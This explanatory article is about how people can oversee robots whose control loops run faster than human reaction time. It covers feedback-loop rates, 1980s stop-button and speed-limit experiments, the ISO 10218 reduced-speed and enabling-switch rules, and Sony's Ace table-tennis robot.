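# Human oversight of robots that sense and move faster than people can react

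## How a robot links sensing to movement, and where a person can step in

Human oversight of robots means directing, watching, correcting and stopping machines that move by themselves. The classic case is an industrial arm that repeats a fixed path behind a fence, with a stop button within a worker's reach. Many newer robots instead read cameras, touch sensors and motor currents many times a second and adjust their movement after each reading, which lets them insert connectors, catch balls and handle soft objects. This speed makes them harder to oversee, because the harm may already have happened by the time a person has noticed an error, decided to act and pressed the button. A person may not notice other errors at all because they are too small or are hidden between the fingers of a gripper.

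How much a robot's faster reaction matters depends on which part of its control a person has to intervene in. Identifying that part requires knowing how the control works.

### Open loop and closed loop

The simplest program for a robot arm that has to push a plug into a wall socket stores a path and plays it back. This is open-loop control, in which nothing that happens during the movement changes the commands. If the socket is 2 mm to the left of where the programmer expected it, the pins hit the faceplate and the arm keeps pushing. In closed-loop control, the robot measures the result of its movement and uses it to correct the next command. When its sensors detect a sideways force on the pins, the arm backs off, shifts a little and tries again.

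Two quantities describe how fast such a loop is, and people often confuse them. The control rate is the number of new commands the controller issues per second, in hertz (Hz). Latency is the delay between an event and the response to it, and end-to-end latency is the full delay from sensor to movement. A robot that issues a command every 10 ms has a control rate of 100 Hz, but if each command is based on an image that is 200 ms old, the arm does not respond to a collision with the faceplate for at least 200 ms.

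Many current robots operate between open and closed loop. They run a policy, a learned program that turns sensor readings into movement commands. The policy usually outputs an action chunk, a short sequence of future movements. Chunks make the motion smooth, but the robot runs open-loop until each chunk is finished. Xue, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of this in *Reactive Diffusion Policy*. A robot peeled a cucumber that a person held in the air and moved just after the peeler had touched it. The score was the length of skin peeled, relative to human demonstrations. Policies that completed each chunk without correction scored between 0.15 and 0.19. Versions with a second, fast network that corrected each step using touch or force readings scored between 0.79 and 0.88. With ten trials per condition, the exact scores are imprecise, but the difference is far too large to be due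 to chance.

Xue and colleagues tried shortening the robot's action chunks from eight steps to two in a wiping task, but successful grasps fell from 100% to 20%. The robot tended to get stuck before grasping, which they attributed to human demonstrators pausing in mid-air. They therefore kept the slow planner at 1–2 Hz and added a separate loop that corrects the movement at 20–30 Hz.

*PACE* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested plug insertion directly. An arm at Xiaomi's robotics company tried to insert a key, a two-pin plug, a three-pin plug, a USB connector and an Ethernet connector, thirty times each, with the target shifted at random within a 25 mm square. Three policies that relied on cameras succeeded in 10.0%, 15.3% and 18.7% of trials. Adding touch readings as another input raised this to 46.0% at best. The paper's own design also uses a sudden change in contact to correct the next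 quarter of a second of the planned chunk of movement. It succeeded in 90.7% of trials, and in 66.7% without that correction. The developers tested their own method, but every policy learned from the same demonstrations, so the comparison is reasonably fair.

### Loops inside loops

A robot arm runs several feedback loops at once, one inside another. Each outer loop computes a target, which the next loop inward is meant to reach before the target changes again.

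DLR's *Controlling Light-Weight Robotics*, an undated page by the German Aerospace Center about its own arms, describes a typical arrangement of three nested control loops. The innermost loop runs at 20 kHz (20,000 times a second) and controls the motor current, which determines how hard the joint pushes. The next loop runs at 3 kHz and uses the motor's position and the torque measured on the far side of the gearbox to keep the joint on course and damp its vibrations. The outermost loop runs at 1 kHz and controls the arm as a whole. During contact, it can make the hand behave like a spring of chosen stiffness, a method called impedance control, so that a plug that hits the rim of a socket gives way slightly instead of jamming.

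The mathematics of two such loops fits in two lines. *Tripody* (2026), about a robot for construction work, gives them in this form, where v is the measured speed of the motor, I the current, U the voltage and each K a fixed gain:

I_ref = K₁ (v_ref − v) + K₂ ∫ (v_ref − v) dt

U_ref = K₃ (I_ref − I) + K₄ ∫ (I_ref − I) dt

In each line, the first term responds to the present error and the integral responds to error that has persisted. The loops are nested only in the sense that the result of the upper line, I_ref, is the target in the lower one. On this robot, the speed loop runs at 5 kHz and the current loop at 15 kHz.

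Other robots run their control loops at similar rates. The humanoid in *Design, analysis and control of the series-parallel hybrid RH5 humanoid robot* (2021) runs its current, speed and position loops at 32, 4 and 1 kHz. *AthenaZero* (Morgan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-armed robot from the RAI Institute that throws, catches and bats balls. Its current loop runs at 16 kHz, its speed and position loops run at 4 kHz, and its motors receive new commands 1,000 times a second.

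Cameras and learned policies are much slower. The visual planner in *PhaForce* (2026) runs at 6 Hz, with a force-based corrector at 24 Hz, and *OmniVTA* (2026) refines its slow plans from touch at 60 Hz. Planning is slow partly because of computing time. Xue and colleagues measured 100 ms for one run of their planner on a fast graphics card. Their correcting network needs less than 1 ms, so the limit there is the sensor, which films a soft gel pad at only 25 frames a second. Vision can be faster when the task is narrow. AthenaZero gets a ball's position 240 times a second from motion-capture cameras around the room, but locating a ball is far simpler than working out from an image how to handle a plug.

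The choice of task is slower still. Chen and colleagues used demonstrations of about 300 steps each, so at their control rate of 20 Hz, one insertion takes about 15 seconds.

| Loop | What it adjusts | Control rate on these robots | Time between updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motor current | Voltage | 15–32 kHz | 0.03–0.07 ms |
| Joint speed and position | Current | 1–5 kHz | 0.2–1 ms |
| Contact force, conventional control | Joint torque | 1 kHz | 1 ms |
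| Contact correction in a learned policy | The next steps of a chunk | 20–60 Hz | 17–50 ms |
| Vision-based planning in a learned policy | The next chunk | 1–6 Hz | 170–1,000 ms |
| Choice of task | What the policy should do | Once per task | Seconds or more |

Fine contact work needs the speeds in the fast rows of this table because contact changes how errors grow. If a hand moving in free air is half a millimetre off course, the robot can correct it using the next camera image. Against a hard surface, the same error immediately produces a force. Xue and colleagues observed corrections smaller than a millimetre during peeling, and the result depended on them.

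Morgan and colleagues note that shorter delays also let a controller vary the stiffness of an arm in contact over a much wider range, from soft to firm. But they add that feedback can soften a contact only after a sensor has measured it, so the arm's physical mass governs the first impact. When they swung a 1 kg pendulum into the wrist of their lightweight robot, the force peaked at 124 N, compared with 208 N for a common research arm with heavier gearing. Neither a controller nor a person can react in time to soften that first impact, so people have to limit it beforehand through their choice of the arm's speed and weight.

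### What a delay costs

Two calculations, meant as illustrations and not measurements, show why a delay that seems short to a person is long for a robot that is touching something. They compare a delay of 20 ms, about the end-to-end latency of a fast table-tennis robot, with one of 230 ms, about a person's reaction time.

Suppose a hand moves at 50 mm/s into a surface that pushes back with 20 N for every millimetre of pressing. If the hand keeps its speed until the response comes, the force is stiffness times speed times delay:

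- after 20 ms: 20 N/mm × 50 mm/s × 0.020 s = 20 N, from 1 mm of travel
- after 230 ms: 20 N/mm × 50 mm/s × 0.230 s = 230 N, from 11.5 mm of travel

The lower figure is roughly the weight of a 2 kg object, and the higher one that of a 23 kg object. In practice, the motors would reach their limit or the pins would bend before the force reached 230 N. The calculation also leaves out the distance the arm needs to stop, which would increase the force in both cases. The same calculation shows how much the hand must slow down if it has to wait for a person to react. To keep the force under 10 N, it can approach at 25 mm/s with the short delay but only at about 2 mm/s with the long one. A movement that takes two seconds at the higher speed would take 23 seconds at the lower one.

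The other calculation concerns errors that swing to and fro, as when a part rocks against the edge of a hole. If the error swings f times a second and the correction comes T seconds late, the correction trails by a fraction f·T of a full swing. Engineers express this as an angle, the phase lag:

phase lag = 360 · f · T degrees

A correction that lags the error by 180 degrees pushes in the same direction as the error, and if it is still strong enough at that frequency, the swing grows. Motors, filters and the mass of the arm cause part of this lag. Suppose they leave 60 degrees for the delay, T. The loop then works up to a frequency of f = 60 / (360·T), which is about 8 Hz for a delay of 20 ms and about 0.7 Hz for 230 ms. If a part rocks three times a second, the 20 ms delay adds a lag of 22 degrees. The 230 ms delay adds 248 degrees, and the correction can then make the rocking worse.

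People can do better than this formula predicts when they know what movement is coming, as drummers do, because they don't have to wait for an error before they act. Robots also use prediction to hit a ball, but a plug slips off a rim without warning.

### Commanding, watching and setting limits

When a control loop is too fast for a person, the natural answer is to let the machine run it and give the person a different job. Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at MIT, developed this idea from the 1960s on under the name supervisory control. In his definition, one or more people give a computer instructions from time to time and continually receive information from it, while the computer runs the control loop through its own sensors and motors. Undersea and space work showed the need for it, because distance and poor communication caused long delays between the person and the machine. *Supervisory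 Control Systems* (Sheridan, Fischhoff and colleagues, 1983) listed such jobs in chemical and nuclear plants, aircraft, ships, urban rail and robotic manipulation in the deep ocean.

An early MIT program let a robot arm take a nut off a bolt without a person steering the turn. The arm gripped the nut, turned it half a revolution and pulled. If the resisting force stayed above a set value, the nut was still on the thread, and the arm repeated the turn. The person had written the sequence and chosen the force, and could interrupt at any time by pulling on a control stick or pressing a stop button.

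Sheridan split the supervisor's work into planning, programming, monitoring, diagnosing, intervening and learning from experience. Only some of these tasks are urgent. A person can spend a week planning but may have only a quarter of a second to intervene.

"A human in the loop" can mean different things. An operator commands the robot's movements directly, on site or remotely, so the operator's reaction time is part of the loop and the calculated 0.7 Hz applies, at least for unpredictable movements. A supervisor watches a robot that moves by itself and may correct or stop it. The fast loops then run without human delay, and the supervisor's reaction time matters only when something goes wrong. Other people only set tasks and limits, such as a maximum speed, a maximum force or a zone that the arm may not enter. They don't need to react, but they have to foresee problems. *Safe Embodied AI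 for Long-horizon Tasks* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) similarly sorts safety methods for robot manipulation by whether they act during planning, while the policy generates movements or during execution.

A person triggers an emergency stop, usually with a button, whereas a safety system triggers a protective stop automatically, for instance when a sensor detects someone too close. A protective stop can begin much sooner. On the arms that DLR describes, the controller can change its mode within 1 ms of detecting a collision, before a person could begin to move a finger. The arm itself takes longer to come to rest.

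### The speed gap and the detail gap

An intervention helps only if the person's reaction time plus the machine's stopping time is shorter than the time between the first visible sign of trouble and the harm. The speed gap is the case in which the person is too late. If a person takes 230 ms to react, a 1 kHz control loop issues 230 commands in that time. When AthenaZero bats a ball, a swing 2 ms too early or too late misses, and no one watching could correct an error that small. The gap depends on the task as well as the robot. If the same arm reaches for the wrong socket, the supervisor may have several seconds, which is enough time to step in.

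The detail gap occurs when a person cannot see or judge what the machine is doing, however much time they have. In the plug trials, the gripper and the plug hid the contact from the cameras, and the camera-based policies mostly failed. A human supervisor might still succeed with the same video, because people interpret images better than those policies do. Some evidence suggests that people also do worse without touch. Chen and colleagues had one operator guide the robot through the same task with and without force feedback, and the demonstrations were more consistent with it.

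Showing the supervisor the force reading would help only partly. An Ethernet connector has a springy latch and needs a steady push, so a rising force can mean either that the plug is going in properly or that it has jammed. Kim and colleagues stress that in longer tasks, an early mistake, such as misreading the instruction, can stay hidden through several steps that look competent and surface only at a later contact.

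The two gaps need different remedies. Slowing the arm to 2 mm/s gives a supervisor time to react to a jam, but it does not make the pins visible. A better sensor display may reveal the jam, but the supervisor may still react a fifth of a second too late to prevent the damage.

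## How quickly people can stop a robot arm: the experiments of the 1980s

A fence protects people from an industrial robot only while they stay outside it. In the 1980s, technicians stood beside a robot arm to program its path. They moved the arm from point to point with a teach pendant, a hand-held box of buttons, and stored each position. They also worked within the arm's reach to repair and adjust robots, often with the power on. Several research groups therefore timed how quickly people could stop an arm that suddenly moved the wrong way.

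### How 25 cm/s became the limit

The limited accident figures of the time suggested that adjusting, repairing and programming robots was dangerous. Helander and Karwan (1987), in *Human Motor Reactions to Dangerous Motions in Robot Operations*, cite a Swedish count of 15 accidents with 270 robots in two and a half years, or one accident for every 45 years of robot operation. Industrial presses, previously the most hazardous machines in industry, had one for every 50 years. *Safe manual control of slow-moving industrial robots* (1987) reports that in a later Swedish study of 36 injuries, 27 of the injured people had been doing one of these tasks. However, most of those 36 accidents involved simple machines for moving material, so Helander and Karwan doubted how much could be learned from them about robots.

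Even a slow arm can crush someone who has no room to retreat. In 1984, NIOSH, the US institute for research on workplace safety, issued an alert after a robot pinned a worker against a steel pole. The worker apparently thought the spot was safe. ISHN's *How to work safely with robots circa 1984* reprints the alert, which recommended gates that stop the robot when someone opens them, with light curtains or floor sensors as a backup. These barriers do little to protect a technician who has to be inside while the arm moves.

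Standards bodies dealt with that case by capping the arm's speed. The American standard of 1986 set a maximum "slow speed" of 25 cm/s for any part of the robot, and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) proposed the same figure, measured where the tool attaches to the arm. Underwriters Laboratories, an American testing company, drafted a limit of 6 inches (15 cm) per second. Japanese guidance recommended that a robot slow automatically to 14 cm/s when someone switched it to teaching mode, but also mentioned a ceiling of 50 cm/s for workers who changed the setting. Helander and Karwan remarked that this made the rule unclear.

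The 25 cm/s limit was meant to let a person recognise a hazard and react, according to *Systems Considerations on Robot End Effector Speed as a Risk Factor* (Etherton, 1987). But only the Japanese figure seems to have come from an experiment with people. *A Model of Human Reaction Time to Dangerous Robot Arm Movements* (Helander, Karwan and Etherton, 1987) called the 25 cm/s limit "clearly arbitrary", and some members of the American committees that dealt with it acknowledged that it was.

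### An arm that moves the wrong way

Sugimoto and colleagues ran the Japanese experiment in 1984. Their subjects included seven male students, three women and one older person. Each pressed a pendant button that should have made the arm rise, but the arm came towards them instead, as if they had pressed the wrong button. They stopped it by letting go of the button, on average 0.53 s after the movement started. Adding two standard deviations, to allow for slower reactions, gave 1.42 s. An arm moving at 14 cm/s travels 19.8 cm in that time. A worker may lean in to 20 to 30 cm from the tool to see it clearly, so the arm would stop just short of their face.

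That margin is weaker than it looks. About 2% of reaction times would exceed 1.42 s if they followed a bell curve, but the actual share may have been larger. Two standard deviations below this average would be a negative time, so the times must have been lopsided, probably with a tail of very slow reactions. The calculation also leaves out braking, which Etherton lists as a separate part of the stopping time, along with the delay in the robot's controller. If the arm took more than 2 mm to brake, it would hit a face 20 cm away.

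At 25 cm/s, the arm would travel 35.5 cm in the same 1.42 s. Helander and Karwan visited a factory where welding robots made frames for computer cabinets. The operators stood about 25 to 50 cm from the welding nozzle when they reprogrammed the robots. There had been no accidents, but a power disruption had made an arm drop suddenly during one programming session.

Helander and colleagues then ran their own pilot experiment. In each trial, an arm moved to a target and back 20 to 30 times, and on three passes chosen at random it went too far. Nine men aged 20 to 60 had to hit a large palm button when they saw this happen. At 15 cm/s, they took about 400 ms and the arm overran by 6 cm. At 25 cm/s, they took 310 ms and it overran by about 7.5 cm. At 45 cm/s, they took about 250 ms and it overran by 10.9 cm. The men reacted sooner when the arm moved faster because its error was easier to see,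 but not soon enough to make up for its speed.

The overrun distance rose in a straight line with speed. The published values fit this equation, with v as the arm's speed in cm/s:

overrun in cm ≈ 3.6 + 0.16 · v

The line may mean that the men noticed the error after the arm had gone about 3.6 cm too far and then needed another 0.16 s to hit the button. Helander and colleagues do not split the time in this way, and 0.16 s is very quick for a response to something seen, so the real division was probably less clear-cut. If the line continues below 15 cm/s, slowing the arm further brings less and less benefit, because even a creeping arm would go more than 3 cm too far, which is enough to trap a hand.

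### The model: noticing, deciding, reaching

The pilot was a first step towards testing a model that Helander and colleagues had built to work out safe speeds. The model compares two times. If the arm is a distance d from the person and approaches at speed v, contact comes after d/v. At 30 cm and 25 cm/s, that leaves 1.2 s. (The paper prints the fraction upside down, as v/d, which is not a time.) The person avoids contact only if

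T_p + T_d + T_m < d/v

where T_p is the time to perceive the movement, T_d the time to decide whether to stop it, and T_m the time to move the hand to the button. An injury can therefore happen in two ways: the person responds too late, or wrongly decides that the movement is harmless and does not respond at all.

**Perception.** The time to notice a movement depends on how much it stands out, which Helander and colleagues write as a single number, λ. They propose

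T_p = I + K · e^−(λ − δ)

Here δ is the faintest movement that a person can be expected to notice, and I is the shortest possible time to notice one, for instance 50 ms. At the threshold, T_p is I + K, for instance 300 ms. With these values, a movement one unit above the threshold takes about 142 ms to notice, and one two units above it takes 84 ms. λ is a weighted sum of the arm's speed, its size, its contrast with the background and the demands of whatever else the person is doing. The researchers expected the effect of those other demands to be the hardest to measure, and the pilot did not vary them. The weights remained unknown, so this part of the model is a proposal for further experiments.

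The choice between stopping the robot and letting it run was modeled with signal detection theory, which describes how people decide on uncertain evidence. Dangerous movements look more wrong on average than safe ones, but some safe movements look alarming and some dangerous ones look normal. A person therefore needs a threshold for how wrong a movement must look before they stop the robot. A low threshold leads to many needless stops, and a high one lets some dangerous movements through. The distance between the average impressions of safe and dangerous movements, in standard deviations, is called d′ ("d-prime") and measures how well the person can tell the two kinds apart.

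Where the best threshold lies depends on how rare danger is and on what each mistake costs:

β = (1 − p)/p × (cost of a needless stop)/(cost of a missed danger)

In this formula, p is the share of movements that are dangerous. The person should press the button when an impression is at least β times as likely to come from a dangerous movement as from a safe one.

An invented example shows how blame affects the outcome. Suppose one movement in a thousand is dangerous, missing a dangerous movement is a thousand times as bad as a needless stop, and d′ is 2. Then β is about 1, and the best threshold misses 16% of dangerous movements and interrupts 16% of safe ones. If a manager starts to blame the supervisor for lost production, a needless stop might become ten times as bad for the supervisor as before, which raises β to about 10. The supervisor's eyesight and attention have not changed, but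 needless stops fall below 2% of safe movements and the supervisor now misses 56% of dangerous ones.

Helander and colleagues warn of this kind of pressure to keep the line moving. They also note that people adjust their thresholds less than the theory prescribes. If the supervisor in the example raised β only halfway, to 5.5, they would miss 44% of dangers, still nearly three times the original share.

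Rarity has the same effect as blame in this formula. If dangerous movements become ten times rarer and nothing else changes, β again rises about tenfold, so a supervisor who adapts to a more reliable robot will miss a larger share of them. The total number missed still falls in this example, because there are far fewer to miss. To reduce both kinds of mistake, an employer has to raise d′, for instance with training, better lighting or movements that are easier to read.

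**Hand movement.** The last step follows Fitts' law, which relates the time for an aimed movement to its distance and the size of the target. Helander and colleagues use this version:

T_m = I_m · log₂(D/S + 0.5)

D is the distance from the hand to the button, S is the button's width, and I_m is a constant of roughly 70 to 120 ms. For a button 2.5 cm wide, the formula gives 0.09 to 0.16 s from 5 cm away and 0.22 to 0.37 s from 20 cm away. At longer distances, doubling D adds about I_m to the time.

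Collins, a researcher at NIOSH, measured how long people take to reach and press a stop button in *Experimental Evaluation of Emergency Stop Buttons on Hand-Held Teach Pendants* (1989). Twelve men watched a robot repeat a task while they held three fingers on a touch pad. When the arm moved erratically, they let go of the pad and hit a stop button on a dummy pendant. Timing began when their fingers left the pad, so it excluded the time to notice the movement and decide to act. Collins tested ten button positions and two sizes. Average times ranged from 0.110 s for a large button on the front of the pendant to 0.169 s for a small one on its left side. Buttons on the front were faster because the hand could move straight to them.

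At 25 cm/s, the arm travels about 1.5 cm in the time saved by the best button. Button size mattered less than Fitts' law would suggest. For a hand starting 5 cm away, the law predicts that halving the button's width adds 59 to 102 ms, but Collins found differences of only 2 to 17 ms. Perhaps people do not need to aim so carefully when they bring a hand down on a mushroom-shaped knob.

Keeping a hand on the stop control saves more time. In *Evaluation of Danger Perception Ability by Tactile Sense of the Aged*, Fukaya (1993) had people sit beside a small robot with one hand on its arm and press a key when it started to move. They took 390 ms on average with a finger already on the key and 718 ms with the hand away from it. When they read a book and had to wait two to three minutes for the movement, they took 608 ms with a finger on the key and 922 ms with the hand away. Having the hand away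 from the key added about a third of a second in both situations. This is modest support for the idea that the times for each stage of the response add up, since Fukaya ran only ten trials per condition.

### Waiting for something that rarely happens

In most of these tests, people knew that the robot would soon do something wrong. Collins told his subjects that the robot was newly installed and malfunctioned frequently, and let each of them practise twenty stops. In the pilot by Helander and colleagues, the arm overran about once every seven to ten passes, and the men had nothing to do except watch it. When planning further experiments, Helander and Karwan recognised that if the dangerous movement comes often enough to measure conveniently, it soon stops being unexpected.

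An average reaction time also leaves out everyone who did not react. *Safe manual control of slow-moving industrial robots* raises the concern that technicians may be too absorbed in programming or troubleshooting to notice the robot's movement. *A Robot Safety Experiment Varying Robot Speed and Contrast* therefore examined both how far the arm overran before nine young men stopped it and how often they failed to respond at all to an unexpected movement.

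Fukaya found that when people had to rely on the sound of the motors, they missed 30% of the robot's starts from 50 cm away and 50% from 150 cm away. The average times of 0.89 and 1.11 s include only the starts they heard. The robot was quiet and the room was about as noisy as an office. Fukaya expected hearing to be no more useful in a factory, where the machines are louder but so are the surroundings.

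A second task slows even people who do respond. In Fukaya's main experiment, nine people aged 64 to 75 and four aged 22 to 24 watched a larger industrial robot while holding the stop button. The older group took an average of 263 ms to respond when they only watched and 377 ms when they also read numbers aloud from a screen. The younger group took 237 ms and 310 ms. The gap between the groups was larger when they did mental arithmetic, at 440 ms for the older group and 292 ms for the younger, although in this test they could also feel the arm move.

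Fukaya compared these times with a limit of half a second, which is how long an arm moving at 30 cm/s takes to cover 15 cm. After adding three standard deviations to allow for slow responses, Fukaya got about 0.5 s for people who only watched. During mental arithmetic, the figures were 0.56 s for the younger group and 0.86 s for the older group. Some of the older people were as fast as the students, but Fukaya advised against simply selecting fast people for this work, because nobody stays at their best when nothing happens for a long time.

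Waiting for two or three minutes clearly slowed people in Fukaya's first experiment, even when they had no other task. Supervisors may watch for hours. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on something where very little happens. Automation tends to leave people with this task while taking away the daily practice they need to step in well. Fukaya notes a partial remedy from quality inspection, where factories deliberately put faulty items on the line to keep inspectors alert. This is harder to do with a robot, because someone would have to stage dangerous movements without endangering anyone.

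Someone who notices the failure may still not know what to do about it. Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris studied this in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995), using a navigation task in which a computer helped with the decisions. After the computer failed, people who had left more of the decisions to it understood the situation less well and took longer to decide for themselves. Operators of 1980s robots faced a similar problem when an arm stood still. Helander and Karwan list five reasons why it might have stopped, including an emergency stop, a fault, the end of the job and a programmed pause. Even experienced operators found it hard to tell which reason applied and when they could safely approach.

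The table below shows how far an arm at the standard limit of 25 cm/s would travel during some of the measured times. The distances are calculated and do not include braking.

| Situation | Time to respond | Travel at 25 cm/s |
|---|---|---|
| Helander and colleagues: warned, watching only | 0.31 s | 8 cm |
| Fukaya: hand on the robot, finger on the key, short wait | 0.39 s | 10 cm |
| Sugimoto: letting go of a button, average | 0.53 s | 13 cm |
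| Fukaya: hand away from the key, short wait | 0.72 s | 18 cm |
| Fukaya: hand away, reading, wait of 2–3 minutes | 0.92 s | 23 cm |
| Sugimoto: average plus two standard deviations | 1.42 s | 36 cm |

People are poor judges of this distance. Helander and Karwan describe an experiment by the Japanese researcher Nagamachi in which students stood as close to an approaching arm as they thought safe. At 46 cm/s, they chose a median distance of 19.5 cm, which the arm would cover in 0.42 s. At 14 cm/s, they chose 1.3 cm, which it would cover in less than a tenth of a second. The slower arm left them less time because they let it come so much closer. Helander and Karwan caution that the students may have been bolder in a laboratory than workers would be in a factory, but a speed limit loses some of its value if people respond to it by standing closer to the arm.

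A recent experiment by NIOSH also suggests that people quickly grow comfortable around fast arms. Haney, Ammons and Choi (2025), in *Effects of robot arm design and movement speed during human-robot interaction*, had 56 people sort objects at a table in virtual reality while a simulated arm worked across from them. Its joints turned at 60, 120 or 180 degrees per second. Even at the lowest speed, a point half a metre from the joint moves at about 52 cm/s. Average fear rose with the arm's speed, but only from 1.18 to 1.67 on a scale from 1 to 6, and trust fell by little more than one point out of 100. Over the 27 trials, fear declined and trust grew. Participants did not move their hands more slowly when the arm was faster.

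The participants in the study by Haney and colleagues knew that the arm could not hurt them, so their calm is weak evidence of how people would behave beside a real machine. The study also did not test whether anyone could have stopped the arm, so it gives no evidence that the participants would have reacted in time.

### The limit and the switch today

Later experiments did not produce a better speed limit that everyone accepted. Karwowski, Parsaei and colleagues (1992), in *Estimation of Safe Distance from the Robot Arm*, tested speeds from 10 to 50 cm/s, recommended 10 to 20 cm/s for teaching and called for a revision of the 25 cm/s limit. In a Korean experiment, reported in *Safe Speed Limit of Robot Arm During Teaching and Maintenance Work* (1993), reaction time depended on the type of failure and on which joint moved, as well as on speed, so it is doubtful that one limit could suit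 every case.

ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots, nonetheless keeps the old limit of 250 mm/s for the reduced-speed mode in which people teach and adjust an arm by hand. The limit does not apply to normal production, where the arm may move many times faster and fences or sensors have to keep people safe. For work without a fence, the standard includes a method that does not depend on anyone's reaction. NIST, the US standards institute, describes it as limiting the robot's speed and keeping enough distance to prevent contact.

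The standard also requires an enabling switch for work close to a moving arm. This is a form of hold-to-run control, so the arm can move only while the person holds the switch and stops when they let go, as in Sugimoto's experiment. The hand has no distance to travel, which removes the time that Collins measured. Modern enabling switches have three positions, because a frightened person may clench their hand instead of opening it. The arm can move only in the middle position, so it stops if the person releases the switch, squeezes it hard, faints or drops the pendant. But someone who has not noticed the danger will keep holding the switch in the middle position, and the arm will keep moving.

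## Two robots that respond within milliseconds: Sony's table-tennis player and a Tokyo robot hand

The arms in the stop-button experiments moved more slowly than a person walks. Sony's table-tennis robot swings its racket at up to 22 m/s, 88 times the 25 cm/s limit for teaching an arm by hand. At the University of Tokyo, a robot hand holds one end of a board while a person moves the other, and it corrects the board's tilt 1,000 times a second. Both robots respond long before a person could. The person closest to each robot is taking part in the task and has no time to supervise it, so any control people have over its movements comes mostly before or between them.

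### From camera to racket

Sony AI, Sony's research division, published its work on its table-tennis robot, Ace, in *Nature* in April 2026. Ace is an arm with six joints on a base that slides in two directions. It covers an area 3.6 m square that includes its own half of the table. Sony AI's *Inside Project Ace* (2026) gives Ace's end-to-end latency as 20.2 ms, compared with about 230 ms for elite human players. Perception accounts for about half of Ace's latency (10.2 ms), according to Sony AI's project website, *Outplaying Elite Table Tennis Players*.

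Nine ordinary cameras around the court photograph the ball 200 times a second. Software finds the ball in each image by its colour and shape, then combines the views to locate it to within about 3 mm. Ace also needs to measure the ball's spin, which bends its flight and changes how it bounces.

Ordinary cameras are bad at measuring a ball's spin. A ball can spin at 9,000 revolutions a minute, or 150 a second. If a camera takes 200 images a second, the ball makes three quarters of a turn between images, which looks the same as a quarter turn backwards. The ball would therefore appear to spin at 50 revolutions a second in the wrong direction. The images would also be blurred, because a ball flying at 20 m/s moves 2 cm, half its own width, during a one-millisecond exposure.

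Sony therefore measures spin with event-based sensors. An ordinary camera records every pixel at fixed intervals, but each pixel in an event-based sensor works independently and sends a signal only when the brightness it detects changes. A moving edge produces a stream of signals, timed to within microseconds, instead of a series of still pictures.

*Event-based Gaze Control System for Accurate Real-time Spin Estimation* (Hu, Schilling and colleagues, 2026) describes how Ace uses three of these sensors. Each one views the ball through a telephoto lens that covers only 1.8 degrees, or about 9 cm at a distance of 3 m. Two small motorised mirrors turn to keep the ball in view, and the lens refocuses within 3 ms. Because the mirrors follow the ball's flight, the remaining signals come mostly from the ball's logo moving as the ball spins.

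The software estimates the spin by trying a possible value and using it to shift each signal back along the ball's surface to where it would have been at one common moment. The shifted signals form a sharp picture of the logo if the value is right and a smeared one if it is wrong. A full search for the sharpest picture takes too long during a rally, so a neural network trained on the results of such searches makes a first estimate, and a shorter search refines it. This takes 3 ms. The quick estimates differ from those of the full search by 8.8% in speed and 6.4 degrees in the axis of rotation.

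Ace's policy uses the ball's position and spin to move the arm, with a new command every millisecond. It still cannot respond within a millisecond, because new positions arrive only every 5 ms and are already about 10 ms old. The arm also lags behind its commands. Mukai, Adodin and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Design for Table Tennis Robot Capable of Beating Professional Players*, found that the racket was up to 12.8 cm behind its commanded position at top speed, a delay of just under 6 ms. Because this lag is predictable, the engineers included it in the simulation in which they trained the policy, and the policy learned to compensate for it.

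Ace's racket is hardly faster than a person's, so its main advantage is how early it can respond. In the Los Angeles Times' *A robot is beating human pros at table tennis* (2026), Sony AI president Michael Spranger says the team kept the robot's speed and reach comparable to a trained athlete's. Mukai and colleagues set a target racket speed of 20 m/s because elite players reach that speed in a smash.

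The table below shows how far things move during the two delays if they keep a constant speed.

| Moving object | Speed | Distance in 20.2 ms | Distance in 230 ms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast ball | 20 m/s | 0.40 m | 4.6 m |
| Ace's racket at its fastest | 22 m/s | 0.44 m | 5.1 m |
| Arm at the teaching limit | 0.25 m/s | 0.5 cm | 5.8 cm |

A table-tennis table is 2.74 m long. A ball that kept a speed of 20 m/s would cross it in 137 ms and be well past the far end before an elite player had begun to respond. People can return fast balls partly because air slows the ball and they can stand back from the table. Mukai and colleagues cite measurements showing that top players hit the ball an average of 0.66 s after their opponent's shot. Players also gain time by predicting shots from their opponent's actions.

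### What people could check in advance

Sony AI used reinforcement learning to train Ace's returns, rather than programming each stroke. In this method, a policy tries actions, receives a numerical reward for good results and gradually changes to increase that reward. The training took place entirely in simulation, starting from situations in recorded human play.

The policy learned from imperfect sensor readings like those it would get on a real court. A second network, the critic, estimated how well each situation was likely to turn out. The critic had perfect information from the simulator, so it could give the policy better feedback than real play would allow. The policy needs this "privileged critic" only during training. It then controlled the real arm without further training.

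Developers who train a robot this way choose the rewards and the physics of the simulation, but they may not know how it will behave. Sony AI reports that Ace tends to hit the ball sooner after the bounce than people do. Peter Dürr, who leads the project, said that this "just emerged" and that the team did not particularly like it. Some smashes that landed on the table in simulation went too far in reality. When Ace played stronger opponents, the team also discovered that its model overestimated how much air slows a very fast ball.

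The developers could correct such problems between matches by changing the simulation or the reward and retraining the policy. For the 2026 matches, they added a reward for anticipating the ball's flight and moving early to a good hitting position. This form of oversight does not depend on anyone's reaction time, but it can only address problems that people have already noticed or foreseen.

Ace's serves are easier to check because they run open-loop. *Ace! Motion Planning of Professional-Level Table Tennis Serves with a Robot Arm* (Torrente, Maeda and colleagues, 2026) describes how the robot tosses the ball from a small cup on the racket's handle, then strikes it with a movement computed in advance. Even with identical commands, the ball's position varies by about 1 cm in each direction 0.7 s after the toss, so the developers looked for serves that would still work if the toss was slightly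 off. Software checked each planned movement for collisions, and 54% of the serves found in simulation also worked on the real robot.

Expert players then tried these serves, and the team put the difficult ones into a library for matches. It later removed serves that tended to lose points. A person can watch a serve many times and reject it before a match. No one can review a return this way, because its exact movement depends on a shot the opponent has not yet played. People can test how the policy handles many different shots, but an opponent may still play a new one.

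### Results against people

In April 2025, Ace won three of five matches against elite players, who had more than ten years' experience and trained for an average of 20 hours a week. It lost both matches against professionals but won one game, as Nature Asia's *Robotics* (2026) reports. In December 2025, it beat two more elite players and one of two professionals.

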